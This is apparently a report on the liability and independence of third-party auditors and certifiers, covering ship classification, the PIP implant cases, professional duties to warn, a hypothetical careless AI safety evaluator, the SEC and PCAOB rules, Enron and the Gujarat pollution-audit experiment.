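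NKK lost a US case eight years after *Marc Rich*. Otto Candies was buying a high-speed passenger ferry and made the sale conditional on NKK restoring the ferry's lapsed classification. NKK issued a clean certificate in January 2000. A surveyor from another society then found a fractured hull connection, missing bilge pumps and corroded fuel lines that created a severe fire risk. Repairs cost $328,096. In *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003), the Fifth Circuit appeals court made NKK pay because it had known that this particular buyer would rely on the certificate.

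The judges stressed that such claims should be rare. They said that people such as sailors, dockworkers and passengers could not sue for negligent misrepresentation unless the society actually knew that it was providing the certificate for their guidance. But the claim was for repair costs under section 552, the rule for financial loss, and nobody on the ferry had been hurt. The remark is therefore weak evidence of how the court would treat a passenger burned in a fire, who could try to sue under section 311 or section 324A instead.

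### The breast-implant cases

European courts have considered a safety certifier's liability for bodily harm. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone. European law required a "notified body", an organization that governments accredit to check certain products, to approve PIP's production. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to a ruling by France's Cour de cassation, the firm's job was to assess PIP's quality system and examine the implants' design file.

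Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV should have made surprise visits and that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

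The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether its certification could stand. The court's Advocate General, who gives an opinion before the judges rule, had given similar advice, according to a press summary (European Court of Justice, 2016). Barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court agreed that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could sue.

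German and French courts reached opposite results. Langenbucher reports that Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV in 2017, finding that it had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV responsible in 2013, an appeals court overturned that decision, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeals court in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that the Cour de cassation later confirmed TÜV's liability, writing that TÜV had failed in its duties of "contrôle, de prudence et de vigilance" (checking, care and vigilance). French judges thought the auditors had seen enough to justify a surprise visit. For example, PIP's orders for the approved gel did not match the amount it needed to make its implants.

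*Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) describes two further rulings in 2024 in which the Cour de cassation again held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect. According to Langenbucher, the German court had by then accepted that patients might have a claim in tort, though not in contract, depending on the facts. The two legal systems therefore disagreed less about whether a certifier can owe patients anything than about what a careful certifier would have noticed. EU rules now require unannounced visits, so a future certifier could not argue in its defense that such visits were not expected.

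### Engineers

An engineer's duty to outsiders comes from belonging to a profession as well as from any particular job. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a client overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also bars engineers from disclosing clients' confidential information unless the law or the code itself requires it.

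This duty goes further than section 324A, because an engineer who has done the work perfectly may still have to report a danger. But it is enforced mainly through professional discipline, and the people in danger can't necessarily sue. Midpage's summary of *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011) describes an engineering firm that tested the chimneys of a beryllium plant in Reading, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and 1982. The tests showed emissions above federal limits. The firm told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbors, some of whom lived less than a fifth of a mile away. Residents sued under section 324A, and a trial judge ruled for the engineers.

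That ruling makes some sense under section 324A, which requires care in whatever service the engineers agreed to provide. They had agreed to measure emissions, and the complaint was that they kept an accurate result to themselves. Their silence is much harder to reconcile with a code that puts the public's safety first.

### Lawyers

Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and secrecy, so their duties to outsiders are weaker. After Enron collapsed, section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to write rules for lawyers who represent public companies before the agency. Under those rules, if Tarn Valley's securities lawyer finds credible evidence that $9 million of pumps do not exist, the lawyer must tell the company's chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's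 audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

This is called "reporting up", because the information stays inside the company. It is consistent with loyalty to the client, since the client is Tarn Valley itself, not the managers who may be defrauding it. Investors benefit only if the directors act. The lawyer may, but does not have to, tell the SEC without the company's consent in order to prevent a serious violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The SEC proposed making lawyers resign and notify it in some cases, known as "noisy withdrawal", but never adopted the proposal. Only the SEC can enforce these rules, so investors can't sue a lawyer for breaking them.

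The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Most states leave that choice to the lawyer, but some require disclosure.

### Therapists

A therapist can owe a duty that overrides patient confidentiality, but only to a narrow group of outsiders. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

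In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The opinion's best-known line, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," means that patient confidentiality gives way when disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others.

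Justice Clark argued in dissent that patients would stop confiding in therapists, who would then be less able to prevent violence. Auditors' clients made the same argument in *Arthur Young*, but it is stronger here because a patient can stop coming, while a company needs a clean opinion from its auditor. Clark also pointed out that therapists are bad at predicting violence, so they would warn about, or lock up, many harmless people. The majority accepted some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

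The duty to warn depends on there being an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighborhood if he were released. The county released him without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a boy there. The same court found no duty to warn, because the threat was against a large group of unnamed children and a general warning would have done little good.

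| Profession | What triggers the duty | What it requires | What happens to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certifier | Agreeing to do work that protects others, or inviting them to rely on an approval | Reasonable care in the check | The certifier may have no duty to tell outsiders what it found |
| Engineer | Danger to the public, especially after a client overrules the engineer | Objecting, then notifying a suitable authority | Gives way to public safety |
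| Securities lawyer | Credible evidence of a serious legal violation | Reporting to senior officers, then directors | Secrets stay in the company unless the lawyer chooses to tell the SEC |
| Therapist | A serious threat to an identifiable person | Reasonable steps to protect that person, often a warning | Gives way as far as protection requires |

### If an approved AI system caused deaths

None of these rulings involved AI, so applying them to AI requires an analogy. Suppose an outside evaluator agrees to check whether a new model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The evaluator tests carelessly and approves the model, the developer releases it, and a criminal uses its help to kill 12 people.

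Because people died, their families could try to sue under section 324A, and they would not have to show that the evaluator knew who they were. They would have a stronger case if the developer had skipped its own tests because it relied on the evaluator's. They would also need to show that the approval affected the release. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the careless evaluation may not have caused the deaths. The surveyor of the *Nicholas H*, by contrast, could keep the ship in port by withholding his approval.

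An evaluator's liability could depend on what it agreed to do. A finding that a model is safe to release resembles the *Good Housekeeping* seal. A report that the model completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks is more like the geological report in *Sutradhar*, and would give a poisoning victim little basis to sue. Evaluators could therefore reduce their legal risk by promising less. The public may not notice the difference. Langenbucher expects people to read any AI certificate as a broad endorsement, even if the certifier examined only one question.

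The biggest difference from the shipping and implant cases is that a criminal directly causes the harm. Open Casebook's *Duty*, a chapter for law students, notes that courts sometimes find no duty when another person causes the harm. *Tarasoff* made an exception for a threatened individual, but a model available to everyone endangers people whom nobody can name in advance, as in *Thompson*. The families could reply that the crime was foreseeable because the evaluator had agreed to check for exactly this kind of crime. That seems the better argument, though a court might reject it.

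The main reason for protecting NKK would not apply to an AI evaluator, because the victims had no contract with the developer and no treaty had divided the risk between them. Steyn's concern that liability would make inspectors defensive would still apply. A small evaluator that could owe $100 million after one mistake might refuse to test the most dangerous models.

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it is unclear whether this must cover claims by injured outsiders. Langenbucher thinks it more likely covers claims by the company that hired the certifier. The EU's revised product liability law treats AI providers as manufacturers, who can be liable without fault, but does not extend this to certifiers. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in October 2025, would not have covered certifiers either. Langenbucher also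 opposes making AI certifiers liable without proof of fault, partly because they often have too little access to the system to be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. An injured person would therefore usually have to prove carelessness under national law, as the women with PIP implants did.

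## Which rules make auditors independent of the companies that pay them?

In 1984 the Supreme Court said auditors must have "total independence" from their clients, but it left those clients to hire and pay them. Although the company still pays the fee, US rules now ban some conflicts of interest, have independent directors rather than managers choose the auditor, and give a regulator access to the auditor's files.

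Cook (1950), an SEC commissioner, described auditors as "hired and fired by management" but required to keep any bias toward managers out of their judgments. Cook thought influence was most dangerous when auditors did not notice it, because even an honest and able accountant could then lack independence. Nobody could enforce a ban on unconscious bias, so most of the rules ban situations that tend to produce it.

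### The SEC's test

The SEC's main rule aims to make auditors independent "both in fact and in appearance", in the words of the text reproduced in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. Auditors fail the general test if they can't judge impartially every issue in the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that they can't. According to Munter (2022), the SEC considers whether a relationship would do any of four things:

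- Give the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, as when the audit partner owns Tarn Valley shares.
- Make auditors check their own work, as when Lowe & Pike designs Tarn Valley's stock records and then audits the stock.
- Turn the auditor into a manager or employee of the client, as when Lowe & Pike decides which dealers get credit.
- Turn the auditor into the client's advocate, as when Lowe & Pike argues Tarn Valley's side in a lawsuit.

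The rule also lists specific relationships that fail the test, but unlisted ones can fail too. The first consideration, if taken literally, would disqualify every auditor, since anyone who earns $1 million a year from Tarn Valley has an interest in pleasing it. The SEC allows ordinary audit fees but bans the worst kinds, such as a fee that depends on the result.

The SEC wrote much of the present rule in 2000, in *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. It covers auditors' investments, their families' investments and jobs at clients, but the fiercest argument was over consulting. If Lowe & Pike earned $1 million from auditing Tarn Valley and $5 million from advising it, a dispute over the audit could lose the firm $6 million, not just the $1 million audit fee. Opponents of a ban argued that nobody had shown that consulting had ruined an audit, and that advising a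 company helped the auditor understand it.

Consultants do learn useful things about a client. But the demand for proof was hard to meet, because outsiders don't see an auditor give in to a client, and if Cook was right, the auditor may not notice either. The SEC compromised by letting firms keep designing audit clients' information systems under certain conditions and doing up to 40% of a large client's internal auditing, while requiring companies to publish what they paid their auditors for other work.

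### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress went much further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An auditor can no longer sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management or recruitment services, investment banking, or legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit. This ban rules out the $5 million contract and many of the cases in which auditors would check their own work. Auditors can still generally sell tax advice to a client if the directors who oversee the audit approve it in advance.

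The Act also requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work to leave an audit after five years in a row, and SEC rules then keep them away for another five. A partner who has grown close to Tarn Valley's finance chief, or whose career depends on the account, therefore has to hand it over, but the firm can stay. Demetrios Logothetis, who became the PCAOB's chairman in February 2026, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, where his last audit client was Coca-Cola. He told investors in April that the firm had audited Coca-Cola for 100 years, according to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*. A new partner who finds an old mistake at such a client has to tell colleagues that their firm has been signing off on bad accounts.

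Jobs at the client are another temptation. An audit manager who hopes to become Tarn Valley's finance chief may not want to annoy the people who could appoint them. Under the Act, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or head of accounting worked on that company's audit at the firm during the previous year. Someone who wants the job badly can wait a year, so this rule is probably the weakest of the group.

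The most important change addresses Cook's complaint about who hires and fires the auditor. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. Committee members can't take consulting fees from the company. If Lowe & Pike refuses to accept the lease accounting, Tarn Valley's finance chief can no longer replace the firm alone. But the finance chief can still complain to the committee that the firm is slow and expensive, and the directors may have no other way to know what the auditors are like to work with. The directors also serve the company and its shareholders, so the bank that lent $50 million has no say in these decisions.

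The SEC's latest amendments to the rules, which took effect in 2021, did not change the general test. Critics think the SEC should have done more to enforce the rules. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) faulted the SEC for ignoring whether firms were obeying the existing rules.

The SEC is reviewing the auditor independence rules again. In December 2025 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, a former Ernst & Young partner, called for "modernizing" them and pointed to audit firms' growing alliances with AI companies, according to The Dig's *Auditor independence*. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the SEC was preparing new guidance on conflicts of interest, and that Hohl said the PCAOB didn't need independence rules of its own. In June he rejected "chatter" that the SEC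 wanted to weaken the standards, according to NYSSCPA's *SEC Chief Accountant Clarifies Agency's Approach to Auditor Independence*.

### When an auditor finds an illegal payment

Independence does little for investors if an auditor who discovers a crime has to keep quiet about it. Easterbrook wrote in 1990 that accountants had no duty to "search and sing". In 1995, Congress gave them a limited duty to do so in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act.

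Suppose Lowe & Pike finds that Tarn Valley paid $600,000 to a "consultant" who is the brother of a foreign water minister. A month later, the ministry gave Tarn Valley a $30 million contract. Under section 10A, whose official text is in GovInfo's *Audit requirements*, every audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the figures. A bribe usually affects them indirectly, through fines or a canceled contract, so the auditor doesn't have to hunt for every bribe. But an auditor who comes across signs of one must follow a set sequence:

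1. Lowe & Pike decides whether the payment was probably illegal and, if so, how it could affect the accounts. It has to do this even if the amount looks too small to matter.
2. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the firm tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
3. The managers and directors get a chance to act. They might investigate, dismiss whoever arranged the payment and disclose the risk to the contract. If that is enough, the sequence ends, and section 10A does not require anyone to tell the SEC.
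4. The firm reports its conclusions directly to the board if three things are true: the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior managers nor the board has put matters right in time, and the firm expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation.
5. Tarn Valley then has one business day to notify the SEC and give Lowe & Pike a copy of the notice.
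6. If the copy does not arrive in time, Lowe & Pike has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. It may resign as well, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from Tarn Valley by Tuesday or from Lowe & Pike by Wednesday.

The auditor therefore breaks confidentiality only late in the process, and only to tell the regulator. Lowe & Pike does not tell the bank or a newspaper. But unlike a securities lawyer, who may choose whether to tell the SEC, it must do so. Congress also protected auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports, and allowed the SEC to fine auditors who willfully fail to send them.

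This design addresses much of Kraakman's worry that a mistaken whistleblower could ruin an innocent company. Tarn Valley can explain the payment before anyone outside hears of it, and once the SEC is told, it can investigate privately. But the auditor judges all three conditions in step 4, whose wording CustomsMobile reproduces. An audit firm that wants to keep the client can decide that a memo reminding staff not to pay bribes was "appropriate" action, or that $600,000 is immaterial even though the bribe puts a $30 million contract at risk. Section 10A works best when the auditor is already willing to upset its client, so it depends on the independence rules.

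### Inspection and discipline

Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and few had much reason to be strict with a rival that might review them next. Congress created the PCAOB to take over these reviews. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine auditors, ban individuals and cancel a firm's registration, which bars the firm from auditing public companies.

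Logothetis said inspectors choose about 55 of a large firm's thousands of audits, partly by risk and partly at random. He recalled from his years at Ernst & Young that firms try to guess which audits inspectors will pick and send "an army of people" to review the papers first. This improves the audits that firms expect to be inspected, which may well be the riskiest, but it may do nothing for Tarn Valley's audit if Lowe & Pike thinks inspectors are unlikely to choose it.

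By law, the PCAOB also can't announce a disciplinary case until it has been settled, and Hohl said in March that firms had taken advantage of this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overlapping Auditor Enforcement in US Falls Under SEC Microscope* (2026). A firm that contests the charges can keep signing audits without investors knowing about the charges. The SEC can discipline auditors too, and Mondaq reports that the agency is staffing a new enforcement group to pursue them.

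The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee. For 2026, public companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). A company that dislikes an inspection can't refuse to pay or choose another inspector, so the PCAOB avoids the auditor's main conflict of interest. But it depends on Congress and on the SEC, which must approve its budget and rules.

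### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025 that dependence nearly ended the board. On May 22 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025) to pass a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC within a year and stopped the SEC from collecting the fee. Flook's *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (2025) reports that the SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the extra work, a quarter of the board's budget. Supporters of the merger promised investors the same protection for a small fraction of the money, but Flook found broad skepticism that the SEC could deliver it.

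The plan failed because of the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that aren't really about the budget out of budget bills that need only a simple majority. On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the merger violated the rule and would need 60 votes, which its supporters did not have.

The board survived with new leaders and less money. Its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the SEC chairman's request, and the SEC later named Logothetis and three other new members (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000. In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an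 eighth less than its 2025 budget.

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality control, the systems it uses to train staff, assign them to audits and check their work. He often cites Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, where by his account technical experts gave the partner in charge the right accounting answer, but the partner was free to ignore it. He compares the PCAOB with the aviation regulator, which checks how airlines maintain their fleets rather than giving passengers a report on 55 selected planes. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he added that inspectors would keep reading individual audit files but choose them differently.

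The argument is good, because a firm that lets one partner overrule its experts will probably produce more than one bad audit. But by law the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. If inspectors spend more time on quality control, investors could learn less about what the inspectors find. Logothetis said he intends for investors to learn more, through clearer reports on individual audits.

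In June the board also proposed dropping parts of its 2024 quality-control standard, QC 1000. One part would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Firms had complained that some requirements cost more than expected and might not improve audits. Perhaps they were right about the cost, but it is odd to rely more on firms' quality control while removing an outside check on it. The CAQ, which represents audit firms, expected final changes near the end of the year (CAQ 2026). Logothetis said in April that he would keep the standard's effective date of December 15.

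In November the PCAOB also created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Its new five-year plan directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. A regulator is useful partly because it can punish careless audits even when nobody loses money, though the plan's focus seems sensible for a board with a shrinking budget.

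### Alternatives to payment by the client

The main criticism of the system is that Tarn Valley still pays Lowe & Pike and can decline to rehire it. Reformers have proposed several ways to reduce or end this dependence, but each leaves the auditor with a reason to please someone.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Whom the auditor may want to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US system | The company's audit committee | The company | The company |
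| Mandatory firm rotation | The audit committee, for a limited term | The company | The company, but less as the term runs out |
| Insurer-chosen auditor | An insurer | The insurer, from the company's premium | The insurer |
| State auditor | A government agency | Taxpayers, or companies through a compulsory fee | The government |

Mandatory rotation changes the least. Suppose Lowe & Pike earns $1 million a year from Tarn Valley and discounts future fees at 10% a year. If it could keep the client forever, refusing to sign would put at risk fees worth about $10 million today. With a ten-year limit, the fees at risk would be worth $5.8 million after the first year, $0.9 million after the ninth and nothing after the tenth. The firm would also know that a rival would soon review its work.

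The European Union generally limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, though countries can allow longer if the company puts the job out to bid. The PCAOB considered a similar limit in 2011 and later dropped it in the face of strong opposition. Opponents argue that an auditor knows a company least when it is new to the job, and Logothetis made a similar point when he described Ernst & Young's century with Coca-Cola as a source of knowledge. Rotation also gives Lowe & Pike a reason to be friendly to Tarn Valley even in its last year as auditor, because once it leaves the job it can sell the company the consulting services that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had barred.

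Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed the insurance model after Enron. Tarn Valley would buy a policy, say for $100 million, that compensated investors for losses from false accounts. The insurer would then hire Lowe & Pike to check the accounts before deciding what to charge. The insurer would want a tough auditor because it would have to pay for losses from any fraud the auditor missed. The premium would be published, and a high one would discourage investors.

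This is the most attractive of the three before the insurer sells the policy, but afterward the insurer's interests are more mixed. If Lowe & Pike discovers in the second year that the first year's accounts were false, announcing it could cost the insurer $100 million. The insurer, now paying the auditor, would then have a reason to prefer silence, so something like section 10A would still be necessary. The insurer would also have no stake in losses above the policy limit, or in harm to anyone the policy didn't cover.

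State auditors would not need to win clients. Congress considered using them when it wrote the securities laws in the 1930s but left the work to private firms. A government agency could send its own staff to count Tarn Valley's pumps, and the finance chief could not replace them. But the agency would need thousands of skilled people at public-sector pay, and politicians could cut its budget after a few unwelcome reports. Politicians nearly abolished the PCAOB, which only inspects auditors, before a procedural ruling stopped them.

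A compromise would keep private auditors but no longer let clients choose them. Companies would pay into a common fund, as they already do for the PCAOB, and a public body would assign Lowe & Pike to Tarn Valley for a fixed term. The firm could then refuse to sign without losing the fee. But it would have less reason to work quickly or well, since satisfied clients could no longer reward it. The public body would therefore have to judge the quality of the firm's audits when assigning its next clients.

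## How well do auditors paid by the audited company protect the public?

The best direct evidence comes from pollution auditors in India, who did poorly. When factories there chose and paid their own auditors, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Nobody has run a comparable test on the auditors of US companies, who work under different rules, so researchers have to judge them by scandals, fraud surveys and inspections.

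### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trader in Texas, used a web of partnerships to keep debt off its balance sheet. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them and made money from them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Andersen knew a good deal about the problem. In February 2001 a group of its executives discussed Enron's huge "off balance sheet" financing and considered dropping the company as a client, according to a memo described in The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Andersen later called the meeting a standard annual review. The executives decided that they could manage the risks and estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, Fox News (2015) reports. In August an Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, took her concerns about the partnerships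 to Andersen. Investigators later found an internal Andersen memo about her warning in 80 boxes of documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*.

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It went bankrupt on December 2. Andersen staff had meanwhile destroyed Enron documents, and the firm dismissed David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, for overseeing the destruction. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty.

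Enron's auditor, Andersen, blamed Enron for its own collapse. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, Andrews (2002) dismissed a report by a committee of Enron's board as "nothing more than a self-review" and said that poor business decisions had brought the company down. But Enron had an outside auditor because it is reasonable to distrust a company's review of itself. Poor decisions also explain Enron's losses better than they explain why investors found out so late.

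Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, defended the firm on television by saying that it was a $10 billion organization and that Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Easterbrook had argued in 1990 that no audit firm would risk its reputation for one client's fees. By that reasoning, Andersen should have refused to sign Enron's accounts, since its fees from Enron in 2000 were about half of 1% of its revenue, but it signed them.

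One explanation is that Duncan had far more at stake in keeping Enron as a client than the firm did. But the February meeting suggests that the problem went beyond one partner, since senior people looked at the risk and thought they could handle it. The threat of losing its reputation can't do much to restrain an auditor that badly underestimates the chance of disaster, because the auditor won't feel that keeping the fee puts its reputation at risk.

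Andersen's collapse is weak evidence that markets punish bad auditors. Its clients also had reason to leave because the firm would lose the right to audit them if it was convicted, and nobody can say how many would have left over the Enron audit alone. A single scandal also can't show how often client-paid auditors give in to their clients, since the public rarely hears about the auditors who refuse.

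### The Gujarat experiment

Measuring how often auditors give in to the companies that pay them requires an independent check of the same facts. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a check, carried out with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules included some of the safeguards that reformers want in accounting. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

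But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
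- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, covering a random 20% of readings. The typical visit came ten days after the auditor's.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year only, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

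This system is close to the common-fund compromise for accounting, but it adds back-checks and pay for accuracy. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
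| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of all readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust, or suspended particulate matter. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Suppose a chimney emits 220 milligrams per cubic meter and the limit is 150. An auditor who reports 140 keeps the client out of trouble without making the plant look suspiciously clean. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a passing number than to measure a very low one.

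The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

The audit firms' honesty depended on who hired, paid and checked them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The results therefore cannot be explained only by more honest auditors joining the new scheme.

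A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

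The researchers can't say exactly which part of the package worked. Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and a higher fee together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There is some evidence on the other two parts:

- When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations after falling through the first year. No such jump occurred at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomize the start of accuracy pay, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.
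- Auditors who had recently been through a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where back-checks were new. This suggests that the risk of a check matters in itself, though the researchers call the evidence tentative.

They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. The reform lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Each year, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit. The size of the effect may not carry over to accounting, because measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is easier than verifying a company's estimate of what its leases are worth.

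### Credit ratings before 2008

Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor. The failures of credit-rating agencies suggest that it exists in finance too. These agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the issuers of the debt usually pay for the grade. The US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

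Many people misjudged house prices, so that could have been an honest mistake. Two studies summarized by Duflo and colleagues help to distinguish mistakes from bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that rated collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than it published.

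Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the credit ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Differences in method alone don't easily explain that pattern.

### Who uncovers fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, while employees exposed 17%. The media and industry regulators also each exposed more than auditors did, although none of them has an auditor's access to the books.

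*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers more than 2,000 frauds that people committed against the organizations they worked for. External audits uncovered at most 3% of the frauds, although 83% of the victims had external audits. Tips uncovered 43%. In ACFE's 2006 survey, external audits uncovered 12%, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because some cases in the 2006 survey listed more than one method of detection.

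The survey is a poor test of whether auditors do their job, because only about 6% of its cases involved false financial statements. Most were thefts and corruption, often too small to matter to readers of a large company's accounts. Lowe & Pike could miss a cashier's theft of $20,000 from Tarn Valley Pumps and still give a correct opinion. The frauds that external auditors found typically cost more than twice as much as those found through tips. The study by Dyck and colleagues is the fairer test, and there too auditors missed most of the frauds that came to light.

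### Counting the frauds that never happened

Defenders of auditing reply that lists of detected frauds leave out the ones that audits prevent. Suppose 20 companies would publish false accounts if nobody audited them, and audits deter 15. Of the five that go ahead, auditors catch one and employees report four. A study of detected fraud would credit auditors with one case in five, even though audits had prevented or caught 16 of the 20. It would also miss the errors that managers correct when an auditor objects before publication.

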